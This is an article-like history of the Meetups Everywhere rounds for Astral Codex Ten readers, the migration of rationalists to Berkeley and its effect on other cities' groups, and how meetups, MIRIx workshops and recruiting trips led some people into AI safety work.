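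In *Meetups Notes (Q1 2025)*, jenn (2025) counted the spring and autumn Meetups Everywhere rounds among the "low-context" meetups in Waterloo, Ontario, which people can enjoy without knowing the background. On this view, a group hasn't failed if a guest comes only in autumn each year. Skyler, who gives advice to people who attend once a year, assumes that there will be such guests.

Before the 2019 round, Alexander wrote that some of the previous year's groups had lasted or reported permanent increases in membership, but he gave no numbers. After the round, he planned to find out how many newcomers had stayed by surveying the organizers again in a year, by which time the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

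### The pandemic and the outdoor return

There seems to have been no round in 2020, because when Alexander announced the next one in August 2021, he called the American tour of 2019 "last time". This time he asked for outdoor meetups. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* listed them in 170 cities, over 50 more than the number of meetups planned in 2019. He added a notice at the top that someone at the Salt Lake City meetup might have had COVID.

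His provisional tour schedule had 15 stops, 11 of them in Europe, ending in Edinburgh in late October. The first meetup, in Berkeley, drew about 125 people, according to his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Thread 187*. The Berkeley meetup two years earlier drew 105.

The 2021 list also included much smaller places, such as Lusk, Wyoming, with a population of 1,526. An organizer from a town of 1,500, quite possibly Lusk, later commented on Astral Codex Ten that the attendees had been himself, his wife and a man from 400 miles away. He said it was a good experience, but he had not held another meetup. The organizer who started Sofia's lasting group that autumn had not been sure there was even one other reader in Bulgaria.

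### From one round a year to two

Spring rounds returned in 2022, this time in addition to the autumn ones. An online index to the blog lists a post from around then titled "Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities". *Meetups Everywhere 2022* lists plans for meetups in 205 cities that autumn, the highest number Alexander has announced.

Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2023* included a meetup in Juba, South Sudan. The autumn total then fell to 183 in *Meetups Everywhere 2023* and 171 in *Meetups Everywhere 2024*. The spring rounds were still much smaller, with "over eighty" cities in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2024*.

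The figures for 2017 and 2018 below are counts of the cities on the lists. Later figures are the totals that Alexander or Skyler announced. A dash means no worldwide figure is available.

| Round | Planned | Confirmed as held | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 64 cities | 43 reported, out of about 65 | about 720 at the 43 |
| August–September 2018 | 87 cities and a ship | – | – |
| Autumn 2019 | 111 meetups | 81 | 1,476 |
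| 2020 | apparently no round | – | – |
| Autumn 2021 | 170 cities | – | – |
| Spring 2022 | about 70 cities | – | – |
| Autumn 2022 | 205 cities | – | – |
| Spring 2023 | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2023 | 183 cities | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | over 80 cities | – | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 cities | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | over 180 cities | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 cities | – | – |
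| Autumn 2026 | over 180 cities | – | – |

The autumn rounds grew quickly until 2022 and have stayed at about the same size since. The spring rounds appear to have more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, but this is less certain. Screwtape and Alexander wrote "over a hundred and eighty cities" in autumn 2025, Astral Codex Ten used the same words the next spring, and Skyler used them again that autumn. The three rounds could easily have been that similar in size, but somebody may also have copied the sentence from one post to the next.

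The lists have omitted planned meetups and included some that did not take place. North Carolina's Research Triangle group was planning a large meetup for 4 October 2025 but was left off that autumn's list because of a clerical error, as its organizer explained in *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025). In spring 2026, a reader complained of going to a listed meetup that was not happening because the date had only been a placeholder. Baghdad was on the autumn lists of 2022, 2023 and 2024 and the spring list of 2026, though its organizer was repeatedly the only person there. It was no longer listed by autumn 2026.

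### Turnout since 2019

Neither Mingyuan nor Skyler seems to have published a worldwide total or a retrospective since Alexander's in 2019, but they kept collecting numbers. Mingyuan surveyed organizers in 2021, and in 2026 Alexander linked to a sheet of previous attendance for most cities, which Skyler uses mainly to warn volunteers what to expect. According to Alexander, attendance has ranged from zero to over a hundred. It is highest in big American cities, especially those with universities or technology companies, and lowest in countries where people don't speak English.

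At 2019's rates, a round of 180 planned meetups would have about 130 confirmed ones and 2,400 guests. Excluding Boston, New York and Berkeley, which Alexander had visited, lowers the estimate to about 1,900. Around 2,000 guests therefore seems reasonable for a recent round, but the newer cities may be smaller than those of 2019, and nobody has checked.

Turnout is hard to predict. About ten people came to a meetup in Cavendish, Vermont, a town of some 1,400 residents, according to a comment on Astral Codex Ten. Leipzig's group has 23 members in its online chat, but only three regulars and no newcomers came to its spring 2026 meetup, where they practiced walking on stilts and discussed AI risk. Six people came in Bloomington, Indiana, in 2021, but a later organizer there recalled on Astral Codex Ten that nobody came to his meetup, and that he walked his dog and talked to someone from a different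 meetup.

In 2019, Alexander cited Norman, Oklahoma, as proof that organizers could find readers in unexpected places. But in spring 2026, an organizer in Oklahoma reported that no two people had met in the state through the rounds since 2021, and did not plan to go either.

The spring 2026 round had meetups in 31 American states. In the comments on that round's list on Astral Codex Ten, Skyler estimated that a little over 20 states had groups that met more often than twice a year. So in roughly two-thirds of the states with a listed meetup, readers were also meeting between rounds. In the other ten or so, the rounds may be the only meetups. Some of the groups that meet more often are older than Meetups Everywhere, so the rounds did not start all of them.

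The autumn 2026 meetups ran from 16 October to 30 November. Alexander expected San Francisco's to be the biggest, and he said in the Astral Codex Ten post *San Francisco Meetup This Saturday* that he planned to attend.

### Imitations

Alexander and Skyler applied the same method to student groups in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* listed 79 effective altruism meetups at universities in 15 countries, partly for people who had been meaning to go to one "for three semesters". Each entry had a link to add the meetup to a calendar. Organizers were to have something ready for the first fifteen minutes, while the first few people waited for others to arrive.

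Readers of another blog, Henrik Karlsson's newsletter, tried the same thing in summer 2026, arranging meetups in 47 cities in 22 countries, according to Escaping Flatland (2026). This first round compares well with the 62 cities in 16 countries that Alexander announced in 2017. The readers had started planning in the newsletter's chat, and after the first two meetups, in Copenhagen and New York, people in both cities were arranging more.

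## Moving to Berkeley and its effect on other cities

Rationalists outside California often complain that their local organizers leave for Berkeley, the network's main hub. Hubs tend to grow. For example, an organization in Berkeley might hire someone from another city, and a friend or two follow. The next person to consider moving then has more people there to live with, date and work for. The group at home has lost one of its keener members, so the others have less reason to stay.

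In the Bay Area, the process seems to have started with organizations moving to be near their donors. The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005, four years before LessWrong existed, partly to keep in closer touch with donors, according to LessWrong's wiki page *The SF Bay Area*. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in 2013. A commenter on *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* thought both had wanted to be near their funders, and that CFAR was the only older organization that had started there. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, moved to the Bay Area in 2016 and 2017 but left for Britain in 2019.

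Mingyuan, who had gone to work for MIRI, estimated in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. She counted about 30 group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and assumed that each had five residents and that half the community lived in group houses, which gives 380 people. The figure is rough, since six weeks earlier she had written of a community of about 300, but the 2019 Winter Solstice sold nearly 300 tickets.

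### The case for one big hub

Alexander thinks the Bay Area is "a terrible place to live in many ways", but he defended it in a comment on Mingyuan's *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020). He argued that MIRI could more easily attract a top programmer there than to Montevideo or Blackpool, and that people who occasionally read LessWrong and might become more involved are more likely to live in the Bay Area than anywhere else the community could go.

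Mingyuan added that people who live near each other exchange ideas more easily and can change jobs without changing cities. She and Oliver Habryka, who led the revival of LessWrong, had each worked for four rationalist or EA organizations. Habryka told her he would probably never have started the revival if he hadn't known another member, Vaniver, socially.

Vaniver's account in the comments partly supports the other side. He had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, and suspected that living there was why he still cared about the site. If he had lived elsewhere, he might have gone to events in person and let the site decline. The project took shape at a New Year's party after he moved to the Bay Area in October 2016, but he wasn't sure that video calls would have worked any worse.

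CFAR found in 2017 that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an "increase in expected impact" among its participants. This is weak evidence that moving makes people more useful, because someone with a promising job offer has a good reason to move, and because CFAR, which is based in the Bay Area, judged the impact.

The social benefits are easier to see. Sarah Constantin had criticized Berkeley's record on ambitious projects, but she was delighted to live on the same street as her friends. Berkeley has a rationalist choir, and enough people know the same songs to sing along at a party.

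These benefits depend on living very close together. Maia's 2023 post *PSA* warned that the community is in Berkeley and Oakland, not "the Bay Area". San Francisco lost people to Berkeley as other cities did, and more easily because the move was shorter. A 45-minute train ride was enough to keep people from events, and some members put up with awful commutes to live near their friends. A San Francisco resident replied that the city had plenty of rationalists, as well as the staff of the big AI companies. The balance may since have shifted toward San Francisco, whose meetup Alexander expected to be the biggest of the autumn 2026 round.

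Another reply came from a member of the Portland, Oregon group, which had about 20 regulars. The member had close friends and found a good range of opinions there, and doubted that a group with 200 regulars would be much better, except for dating and professional contacts. This is a strong argument against moving for someone who wants a social life and already has a job.

### What other cities lost

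Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and longtime member of the New York group, made the best-known complaint in *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture*. LessWrong's wiki dates the post to November 2017, but he must have written it in August, between Constantin's post on the 8th and his own follow-up on the 20th. He wrote that many of the best people were leaving for Berkeley and "hollowing out" their local communities. He thought they felt free to leave because they believed local groups existed to supply the real community with people, and some said "the rationalist community" when they meant the people in Berkeley.

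Mowshowitz also feared that people were wasting their potential in Berkeley. From Constantin's description of a supportive home for outsiders, he concluded that people who might have helped save the world were learning to live pleasantly instead, though he said that residents could judge better. Raymond Arnold, who was driving across the country to move there, had the opposite impression. Whenever he visited, he felt an excitement that made trying to save the world seem normal.

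*The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), by Vancouver organizer Evan Gaensbauer, collects accounts from several cities. Mowshowitz's contributions that year seem to be comments on this post. Gaensbauer later credited Mowshowitz with a 2018 post calling recruitment to Berkeley "very aggressive", but the original attributes those words to another community member.

In Melbourne, a whole generation of leading members left at about the same time, many to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. The community there stayed healthy, which Gaensbauer considered lucky. Seattle lost at least half a dozen people, including organizers, in less than two years, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. It recovered after the rationalist and EA groups effectively merged.

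Few members left Vancouver, because Canadians cannot easily settle in the United States, but the group there still declined. Several members came back from CFAR workshops full of wonder, then grew depressed because they thought nothing similar was possible at home. A commenter pointed out that they were comparing Vancouver with a workshop, and that people in Berkeley had the same slump when a workshop ended. Gaensbauer agreed. The Vancouver group revived once members focused on improving it, and the number of rationalist houses there grew from two to four in six months.

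New York is the most disputed case. Mowshowitz wrote that most of the group's leading early members had moved to Berkeley, that the group had collapsed for years as a result, and that it had nearly lost its only meeting space after two more people recently left. In 2018 he was no longer willing to build up a community whose members might be recruited to Berkeley. People kept trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before he wrote.

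Other New Yorkers drew different conclusions from this. One had returned from a CFAR workshop that March determined to improve the Tuesday meetups, and had since helped the group find new members and a second venue in a penthouse. His wife and several of his best friends had come to New York from the Bay Area. Another, who hosted the meetup at home, found it "very hard to constantly lose friends" and couldn't recommend investing much in a local group, but still thought most heavily involved people would be happier in Berkeley.

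The argument is hard to settle partly because, as the host's view shows, a move can be good for the person who moves and bad for the ten people left behind. Nobody has weighed the benefit against the harm. Another commenter fairly objected to the word "raiding" because people who move have made their own choice, but Seattle still needs a new organizer.

Gaensbauer also argued that the pattern could harm Berkeley. If experienced people left local groups faster than the groups could train successors, the groups would close and Berkeley would run out of recruits. The reasoning is sound, but he had no figures for how quickly people left or successors were trained, and he had sought out groups that had suffered. The network has not collapsed since, and many American groups still meet between Meetups Everywhere rounds.

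Surveys of where people live show much less concentration than these stories suggest. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists, the Bay Area was the most common home, but only 100 of 1,163 respondents lived there. Among Alexander's readers in 2017, New York had the most people who wanted a meetup. One of Gaensbauer's commenters concluded from similar data that there were plenty of medium-sized groups. Another replied that surveys count all respondents equally, and that weighting them by how much work they do would give very different results. A city's survey numbers could stay almost the same even if the few people who ran its group moved away.

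Berlin's EA group had about 30 regulars in 2019, and some 200 people had come to at least one event. But its coordinator, Manuel Allgaier, wrote that "most of the most engaged" members had moved to Britain or the United States to work for EA organizations. He was commenting on *"EA residencies" as an outreach activity*, in which Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, suggested that people from the Bay Area spend about a month working from another city and meet its local group in the evenings. Allgaier wanted such visitors because Berlin had little personal contact with the organizations. He was writing only about the EA group and did not say how many members had left. Berlin's rationalist community has since remained one of the largest in Europe.

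By 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of this. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* he wrote that effective altruism now drove most of the migration, and that rationalists elsewhere resented Berkeley less because AI safety seemed more urgent to them. He still worried about organizers, because major organizations were increasingly likely to hire anyone who ran a local EA group well. The Centre for Effective Altruism advertised its grants for organizers as good preparation for other jobs. Gaensbauer had not run a group for a few years by then, so he is less reliable on how rationalists felt than on the grants.

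### Lonely in Berkeley

People who moved did not always find the community they had come for. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), by the founder of a shared venue for rationalists and effective altruists, reported that many members, including the founder, felt lonely, depressed or anxious. According to an account of one Bay Area Solstice, its theme was that people kept arriving for a community that wasn't there, and everyone wanted time with a tiny number of well-connected people.

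Gaensbauer's commenters explained how this can happen in a city full of rationalists. Few public events filled up, but much of the social life took place at private parties. A host might invite 50 to 100 of the roughly 200 people in the area, and those left out might never hear of it. Many residents already had as many friends as they could keep up with. In a group of ten, by contrast, people notice a newcomer. The venue was meant to help by offering events open to anyone, and its founder used them to decide whom to invite to smaller gatherings.

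Rent was the other obstacle. In 2017 a three-bedroom house on Ward Street, which was becoming the center of the Berkeley scene, rented for $4,100 a month. Sharing made this manageable, and one person who spent six years in North Oakland paid more than $1,000 a month in only one of them. But people who could afford the city only by living in a group house also had to find one that would accept them.

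### The search for somewhere else

The pandemic gave the community a chance to leave Berkeley. By September 2020, most of the rationalist houses Mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved, and people could work from anywhere. She invited readers to propose a new hub. Past suggestions had included Prague, "wherever the speaker is from", a castle and a private island.

Many people might have preferred another city if everyone else had moved there too, but nobody wanted to go first. Alexander suggested an assurance contract, in which people promise to move only if enough others promise the same. Libertarians had voted for New Hampshire and pledged to move there once 20,000 people had signed, and he thought 50 might be enough for rationalists. He said he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part.

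Replies to *The rationalist community's location problem* showed how much people's needs differed. An independent researcher had moved to Las Vegas and got 50% more space for about half the rent, which let them put off worrying about money for more than a year. By one estimate, a software engineer considering Berlin might have to take a 70% pay cut. Two AI safety researchers in Reno offered a spare room for $400 a month. It was still empty a year later, though they said they hadn't tried very hard to fill it.

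Some commenters wanted several hubs because a single one could fail all at once, for instance if a harmful idea or bad norms took hold there. Others worried that living among people who agree makes it harder to notice mistakes. One Berkeley resident felt unable to speak freely with anyone except rationalists, while another had found good company among students, programmers and startup founders. Nobody offered evidence that opinions in Berkeley had become more alike than those in other groups.

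Mingyuan concluded in November that the community should stay in the Bay Area, although she suspected she disliked it more than most residents did. She and her housemates had gone through all the rationalists they knew and found only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. If the community had to leave California, she favored Boston, or Oxford if it had to leave the country. She also wanted people to support smaller hubs such as Prague, but had no concrete plan for this.

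MIRI kept looking for a new location. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger wrote in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that it had spent hundreds of hours searching and would very probably move. The favorites were properties near Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York, with woods for researchers to walk in. Commenters objected that both were too far from big cities, which would put off recruits whose partners also needed jobs. Seven weeks later MIRI called off the move because it was unsure of its research strategy and did not want to pay for a site it might outgrow or abandon. It had also grown worried about Bellingham's dark winters and Peekskill's Lyme-carrying ticks.

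Effective altruists continued the discussion in *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* (2022). A commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, who was trying to build up Austin, thought hubs would form on their own if people lived where they liked and started projects there. MIRI's search suggests that this is easier than moving an existing hub, since a handful of people can start something in Austin without persuading 400 others to move.

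### Lighthaven and the long weekend

People have had more chances to visit the Berkeley hub without moving there since its Lighthaven campus opened for bookings in September 2023. Lighthaven hosts conferences such as LessOnline, which draws guests from many cities. Local residents can also attend its weekly reading group.

In December 2025 Skyler warned that a wonderful weekend in Berkeley is a poor reason to move there. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* describes a man who loves LessOnline, moves to Berkeley, and discovers that half his new friends live in places like Austin and Seattle. The others have jobs, and he no longer gets catered lunches. The man is a composite of several real people, so the story doesn't show how often this happens. Skyler also works at Lighthaven events and was selling tickets to the New York megameetup the following week, so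 he had reasons both to praise Berkeley and to criticize it.

Skyler's own move went better. The people Skyler liked best at a megameetup in New York were from Boston, so Skyler kept visiting them and moved there in November 2019. Boston now has so many events that when Skyler tried to schedule a board game night, nearly every evening that week already had something else on.

Someone who had been active in both New York and Berkeley replied that moving west had been "an incredibly good decision" and that they were thriving more than they had in any other city. But they wanted to spend almost all their free time with rationalists, and they knew of people without a job in the community who had taken years to find friends. Arnold, who also still chose to live in Berkeley, warned that newcomers could find it harder to join a community there because so much of the social life revolved around work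 and so many events competed for people's time.

There are no figures on whether guests at Lighthaven attend more or fewer meetups when they get home. A few weekends a year can hardly replace a weekly group. These trips can help a group if guests befriend its members and keep visiting them, as Skyler did in Boston, or return with ideas, as the New Yorker did from his CFAR workshop. They hurt a group when its organizer decides to stay in California, or when everyone comes home convinced that the real community is somewhere else, as once happened in Vancouver. The evidence is thin, but as long as people go home afterwards, travel probably helps local groups more often than it replaces them.

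Other areas also draw rationalists away from nearby cities, on a smaller scale. A reader in the Virginia suburbs of Washington told Skyler that they had tried to start regular casual events in the city, but usually ended up driving to Maryland, where there were rationalists in Rockville and Baltimore.

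## How local groups led people into AI safety work

Many of the leading members who left Melbourne went to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Their local group may have led them to this work, or they may have already been heading toward it and enjoyed the company. The difference matters to anyone who supports meetups in the hope of making AI safer, as Mingyuan did.

A local group can bring someone into AI safety work in four ways. A guest may hear for the first time why advanced AI might do serious harm. Someone who has known the arguments for years may start to take them seriously after talking to people who already do. People may meet a future employer or collaborator. Organizers may learn skills, such as recruiting and running events, that AI safety organizations need. Most first-person accounts describe several of these.

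### Hearing the arguments and believing them

Probably few people first hear about AI risk at a LessWrong meetup, because notices on LessWrong or Alexander's blog reach people who already read those sites, where AI has always been a regular subject. The most likely exceptions are friends whom regulars bring along. In New York, such friends accounted for most of the early growth.

Effective altruists show a similar pattern. In their 2014 survey, 257 people had first heard of the movement through LessWrong and 126 through a friend, but only 12 through a local group, according to *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*. When respondents could choose several things that had drawn them in, 97 included a local group, so groups seem to have done more for people who already knew the ideas. The survey probably undercounted groups, because it reached many people through LessWrong and Facebook, and because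 some members of a local chapter may have credited its parent organization. But even a large correction would leave groups far behind LessWrong as a first contact.

One example is the Bay Area guest who sharply raised their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster after a talk with Salamon in 2009. The guest already had an estimate, so they must have heard the argument before, and the talk changed how seriously they took it. It is unclear whether they still held the new estimate a week later or ever acted on it.

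Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, went into AI safety after getting involved in the rationality community during graduate school. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalls becoming convinced through the community that the long-term future and AI safety were important. She had already studied mathematics, statistics and computer science, and her PhD was partly in machine learning, so she had most of the skills for the work before she wanted to do it. She credits the community as a whole, so some of the persuading may have happened online.

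Reading about AI risk on LessWrong in the summer of 2011 did not persuade one effective altruist, who was committed to global health and didn't want another cause competing for the money. They also couldn't see how a donation to MIRI would help, and the people involved all seemed to be Californian tech workers with a culture they didn't share. A good conversation at a meetup might have explained how a donation would help, but a room full of programmers would have confirmed the impression about culture.

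These conversations can also happen outside meetups. Josiah Lopez-Wild, a graduate student in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, says he would not have taken AI safety seriously as a field without his talks with Daniel Herrmann, an older student in his department. A university brings people with similar interests together every day, compared with at most one evening a week for a meetup.

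### Boston and the Future of Life Institute

Krakovna's involvement with rationalists also led her to co-found the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. Her co-founders were Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. In May 2014 the institute was a group of volunteers in the Boston area. Local scientists, researchers and rationalists came to its brainstorming meetings, and smaller groups then met to work on particular projects.

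In January 2015 the institute hosted a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and MIRI compiled its technical research agenda in preparation for it. The conference produced an open letter and a research priorities document that cited MIRI's agenda extensively, as Nate Soares recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*.

This is a strong case of people finding collaborators through a local community, although other factors mattered too. Tegmark was an established physicist and Tallinn had made a fortune from Skype, so they could probably have started an institute without the community's help. But they might have found it harder to recruit volunteers who already cared about the subject, and Krakovna might not have joined them.

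Soares took a shorter route. He was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterward. Within about a year and a half he was running the organization. MIRI held that workshop for people it hoped might do research, so his case is evidence of how workshops, rather than local groups, led people into AI safety work.

### MIRIx

Some people tried to bring MIRI's workshops to their own cities. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics PhD student at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to run similar events with a few others. They called the events something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI objected that the name made MIRI sound like the host. MIRI suggested "MIRIx", after TEDx, the independently organized version of the TED talks.

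*Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting* announced a session at 10 a.m. on a Saturday in June, evidently in 2014, with food paid for by MIRI. Anyone who could follow MIRI's publications was welcome. The subject was the abstract mathematics of a system that keeps its goals consistent when it reasons about itself. The organizers excluded ways of making such a system fast enough for practical use because they wanted to reduce the risk of extinction and feared that such work could increase it.

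At one early workshop, people divided their time among three serious mathematical problems. They looked for a notion of truth that would get around Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. They worked on adapting Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, to logical statements. They also tried to turn inconsistent probabilities into consistent ones. The hosts kept discussing that last problem for seven hours after the workshop officially ended, but it turned out to be a dead end.

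Garrabrant joined MIRI's research team at the end of 2015, as MIRI (2015) confirmed in its newsletter. MIRI announced the hire in *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), calling him one of the most impressive attendees of its Summer Fellows Program and praising the steady stream of results he was posting on an online research forum. The announcement did not mention MIRIx, but MIRI was writing to its donors and had a reason to mention its own program first. Even so, Garrabrant's interest cannot have come from MIRIx, because he wanted workshops before Los Angeles had any. More likely, MIRIx gave him practice and people to work with, and it may have brought him to MIRI's attention sooner.

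The same announcement introduced several other researchers but did not credit a local group with leading any of them to the work. Andrew Critch had co-founded CFAR, Mihály Bárász had attended MIRI's earliest workshops, and Jessica Taylor had been working with MIRI in her spare time for months.

MIRI eventually listed 15 MIRIx groups, in places as far apart as Canberra, Zagreb and Kagoshima. It reimbursed organizers' expenses and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting. A workshop could last several days, or it could be some friends reading papers, scribbling on a whiteboard and going out to dinner. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire. The Vancouver contact, Evan Gaensbauer, also collected other cities' complaints about losing people to Berkeley, where MIRI was based. MIRI had discontinued MIRIx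 by 2024.

A local group can also introduce a technical subject without teaching it. In January 2019 the organizer of an AI safety meetup in Paris held an evening on training AI systems from human preferences. Guests could prepare with a podcast, a blog post or the original paper, depending on their level. They all felt familiar with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because they had heard the term a lot, but none of them could explain its basic setup. An evening like this may lead someone to study the subject, but they would still need months of work to get a research job.

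### What organizers learn

Several organizers went on to work for the organizations at the center of the network. Jasen Murray and Mingyuan, for example, worked at MIRI, and Raymond Arnold went to LessWrong. Arnold works on a forum where AI safety is one of many topics, so his job counts as AI safety work only if the field includes that kind of support.

Organizing meetups is good practice for jobs such as running a training program for AI researchers. *Rationality Meetup Organizers Retreat* describes sessions that nomagicpill attended at a retreat for meetup organizers in Berkeley. They covered defining a community's purpose, recruiting and advertising, welcoming and keeping members, and organizing projects, which would also be useful to someone about to run such a program.

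Organizers also meet people they would otherwise have no excuse to talk to. Krakovna found that running events for the Future of Life Institute introduced her to AI researchers and kept her up to date with the field, which led her to shift her thesis further toward machine learning.

But people who volunteer to organize things tend to be energetic and committed, and employers like to hire such people whether or not they have run a meetup. Murray may have learned a lot from keeping the New York meetups going, but he must have been fairly reliable already.

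### Recruiting on the 2019 tour

Buck Shlegeris is the clearest case of someone who went to meetups to recruit. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he wrote in November 2019 that he divided his time at MIRI about equally between technical research and outreach. He handled applications for workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers, and managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months. If he met a promising programmer at a meetup, he could suggest a workshop, a grant or an interview.

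That autumn he and several other effective altruists joined Alexander's American tour, traveling along the East Coast for five days to visit Slate Star Codex meetups and EA groups. Alexander wrote in *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* that they hoped to nudge people into the "recruiting pipeline for EA organizations".

In *"EA residencies" as an outreach activity*, Shlegeris wrote that he wanted to find promising people at the meetups and spend a few hours with newer effective altruists, such as students who were excited about AI safety but did not know much about it yet. He also hoped to meet people who were "in holding", doing a PhD or earning money in a technology job, and motivate them so that they might move into more useful work within about a year. A lesser aim was to exchange arguments with people already deeply involved.

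He had good reason to think conversation could persuade people whom essays had not. He wrote that smart people who doubt that AI is a serious risk have often noticed something true about the world that the arguments they have read do not address. An essay that answered every such objection would be extremely long, but in conversation, somebody who knows the subject can answer the one objection a person has. This suited readers of Alexander's blog, many of whom had heard the arguments and remained unpersuaded.

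Shlegeris admitted that effective altruists, including himself, sometimes sketch an argument full of holes and expect people to accept the conclusion. He noticed this when he argued with people who had thought about a subject for longer than he had. A visitor from Berkeley can give someone better reasons for a belief, but a quick and confident visitor can also win an argument they ought to lose, and newcomers have difficulty telling the difference in an informal conversation.

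He thought the trip had been good and that its results mostly matched his predictions. But he did not say how many people were recruited, and nobody seems to have kept track of the guests he talked to. His main complaint was that the group spent less than 24 hours in each city and missed anyone who was busy that day.

He therefore proposed month-long working visits, or residencies. The idea appealed to Berlin's EA group, where about ten people interested in safety were studying or working on AI-related subjects. In his example, Alice stays mostly in Boston but spends a weekend in New York and a few days at Yale. He argued that twenty hours of conversation are worth more if she can choose the best twenty from a ten-day stay. She can also see people twice and meet the friends they recommend.

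Students who ran EA groups liked the idea but worried about who would come. Neel Nanda, then at Cambridge, thought an outsider from a bigger community could seem patronizing, and that manners that seem friendly in the Bay Area might strike British students as arrogant or weird. An organizer at Yale said some members had already had bad experiences with rationalist effective altruists from the Bay Area. On the 2019 trip, most of the visitors to Yale left after about an hour. The organizer also feared that students who had never met a professional effective altruist would mistake one visitor's opinions for those of the whole movement, but still wanted Yale to be a stop.

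Another commenter said that if a student talks to only one expert, that person's view tends to dominate, however often the expert adds that it is just an opinion. The commenter had not really felt that serious people disagree until meeting several who did. Meetups can help because a guest who has just heard a convincing argument can find someone else in the room who strongly disagrees with it.

An organizer with two years' experience at Stanford listed what kept interested people from doing such work full-time. Some lacked the skills, or thought they did. Others felt they would give up too much by changing careers, or disagreed about which problems mattered. The organizer's own biggest obstacle had been doubting that they could make much difference. Talking with a visitor can ease doubts and may change someone's priorities, but it will not teach them machine learning, which is presumably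 why MIRI also offered grants.

Someone tried the idea at the University of Pennsylvania and posted the lessons in November 2021. By then there was good evidence that universities were better places to recruit than meetups.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

The evidence came from a survey by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety and effective altruism. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, meaning work to benefit the distant future. This work included AI safety, preventing pandemics and expanding the effective altruism movement, so the results cover more than AI safety.

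Eli Rose and Claire Zabel sent a survey to 242 people whose careers they or their advisers expected to be especially valuable. Open Philanthropy paid each respondent $200 to answer questions that typically took about three hours, and 217 replied. The response rate was excellent, but the sample consists almost entirely of successes. It excludes anyone who came to a meetup, found the talk of AI absurd and never returned.

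Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose then showed them a list of 34 organizations, works and meeting places, and they rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points: 1 for slight help, 3 for help, 10 for a lot of help, and the equivalent negative numbers for hindrance.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose (2021) credited organizations with 60 to 70% of the total impact, books and other writing with 20 to 30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms with 10 to 20%. That last category also included local EA groups, online forums and Facebook, so LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetups can have received only part of that 10 to 20%.

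It is unclear how large a part LessWrong and Slate Star Codex meetups played. Respondents rated them by name, but Rose left them out of the detailed analysis of groups and published only the ten highest scores on each measure. In open-ended answers, 217 people chose the four or so factors that had helped them most, and the organizations in third to fifth place had fewer than 16 mentions each. Rose did not include the meetups among the strongest influences, so they probably had fewer than 16 mentions too.

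Meetups may still have helped indirectly. Direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit when Rose counted it separately, and respondents may have met some of those people at meetups. A respondent who made a friend at a meetup in 2014 and took the friend's advice about a job in 2018 would naturally name the friend. The answers also depended on how Rose asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one influence as most important in their own words, then chose a different one when they saw the list.

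Respondents mentioned EA groups in the open-ended answers far more often than anything else on the list. But Open Philanthropy found that university groups earned 64% of the points that went to groups, or 76% after giving more weight to the people with the most promising careers. Groups at just four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, earned 44%, or 53% with the same weighting.

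Timing may explain part of this. Open Philanthropy reported that respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, when many people are at university and have not chosen a career. Guests at a city meetup are more likely to already have a job that they would have to give up. But students at those four universities were likely to have impressive careers anyway, and Rose and Zabel picked respondents for their careers. Quite a few respondents had also founded or organized the groups they credited, and some said that this role made them more involved.

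Training programs do well for a related reason. CFAR scored highly on some measures because of its own workshops and the ones it helped MIRI run. People apply to those workshops and staff choose whom to admit, so nearly everyone who attends is already interested and fairly able. Meetups are open to anyone, so a smaller proportion of their attendees probably end up in AI safety. That would not show that meetups do less for each person who attends.

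Respondents also reacted negatively more often to items associated with rationalists than to the others. Rose counted 10 of the 34 items as rationalist, and some of them were popular. Hindrance accounted for less than a tenth of the points for all but a few items, so harm was rare. But the people most put off by rationalists were the least likely to be in the sample.

### What the EA surveys count

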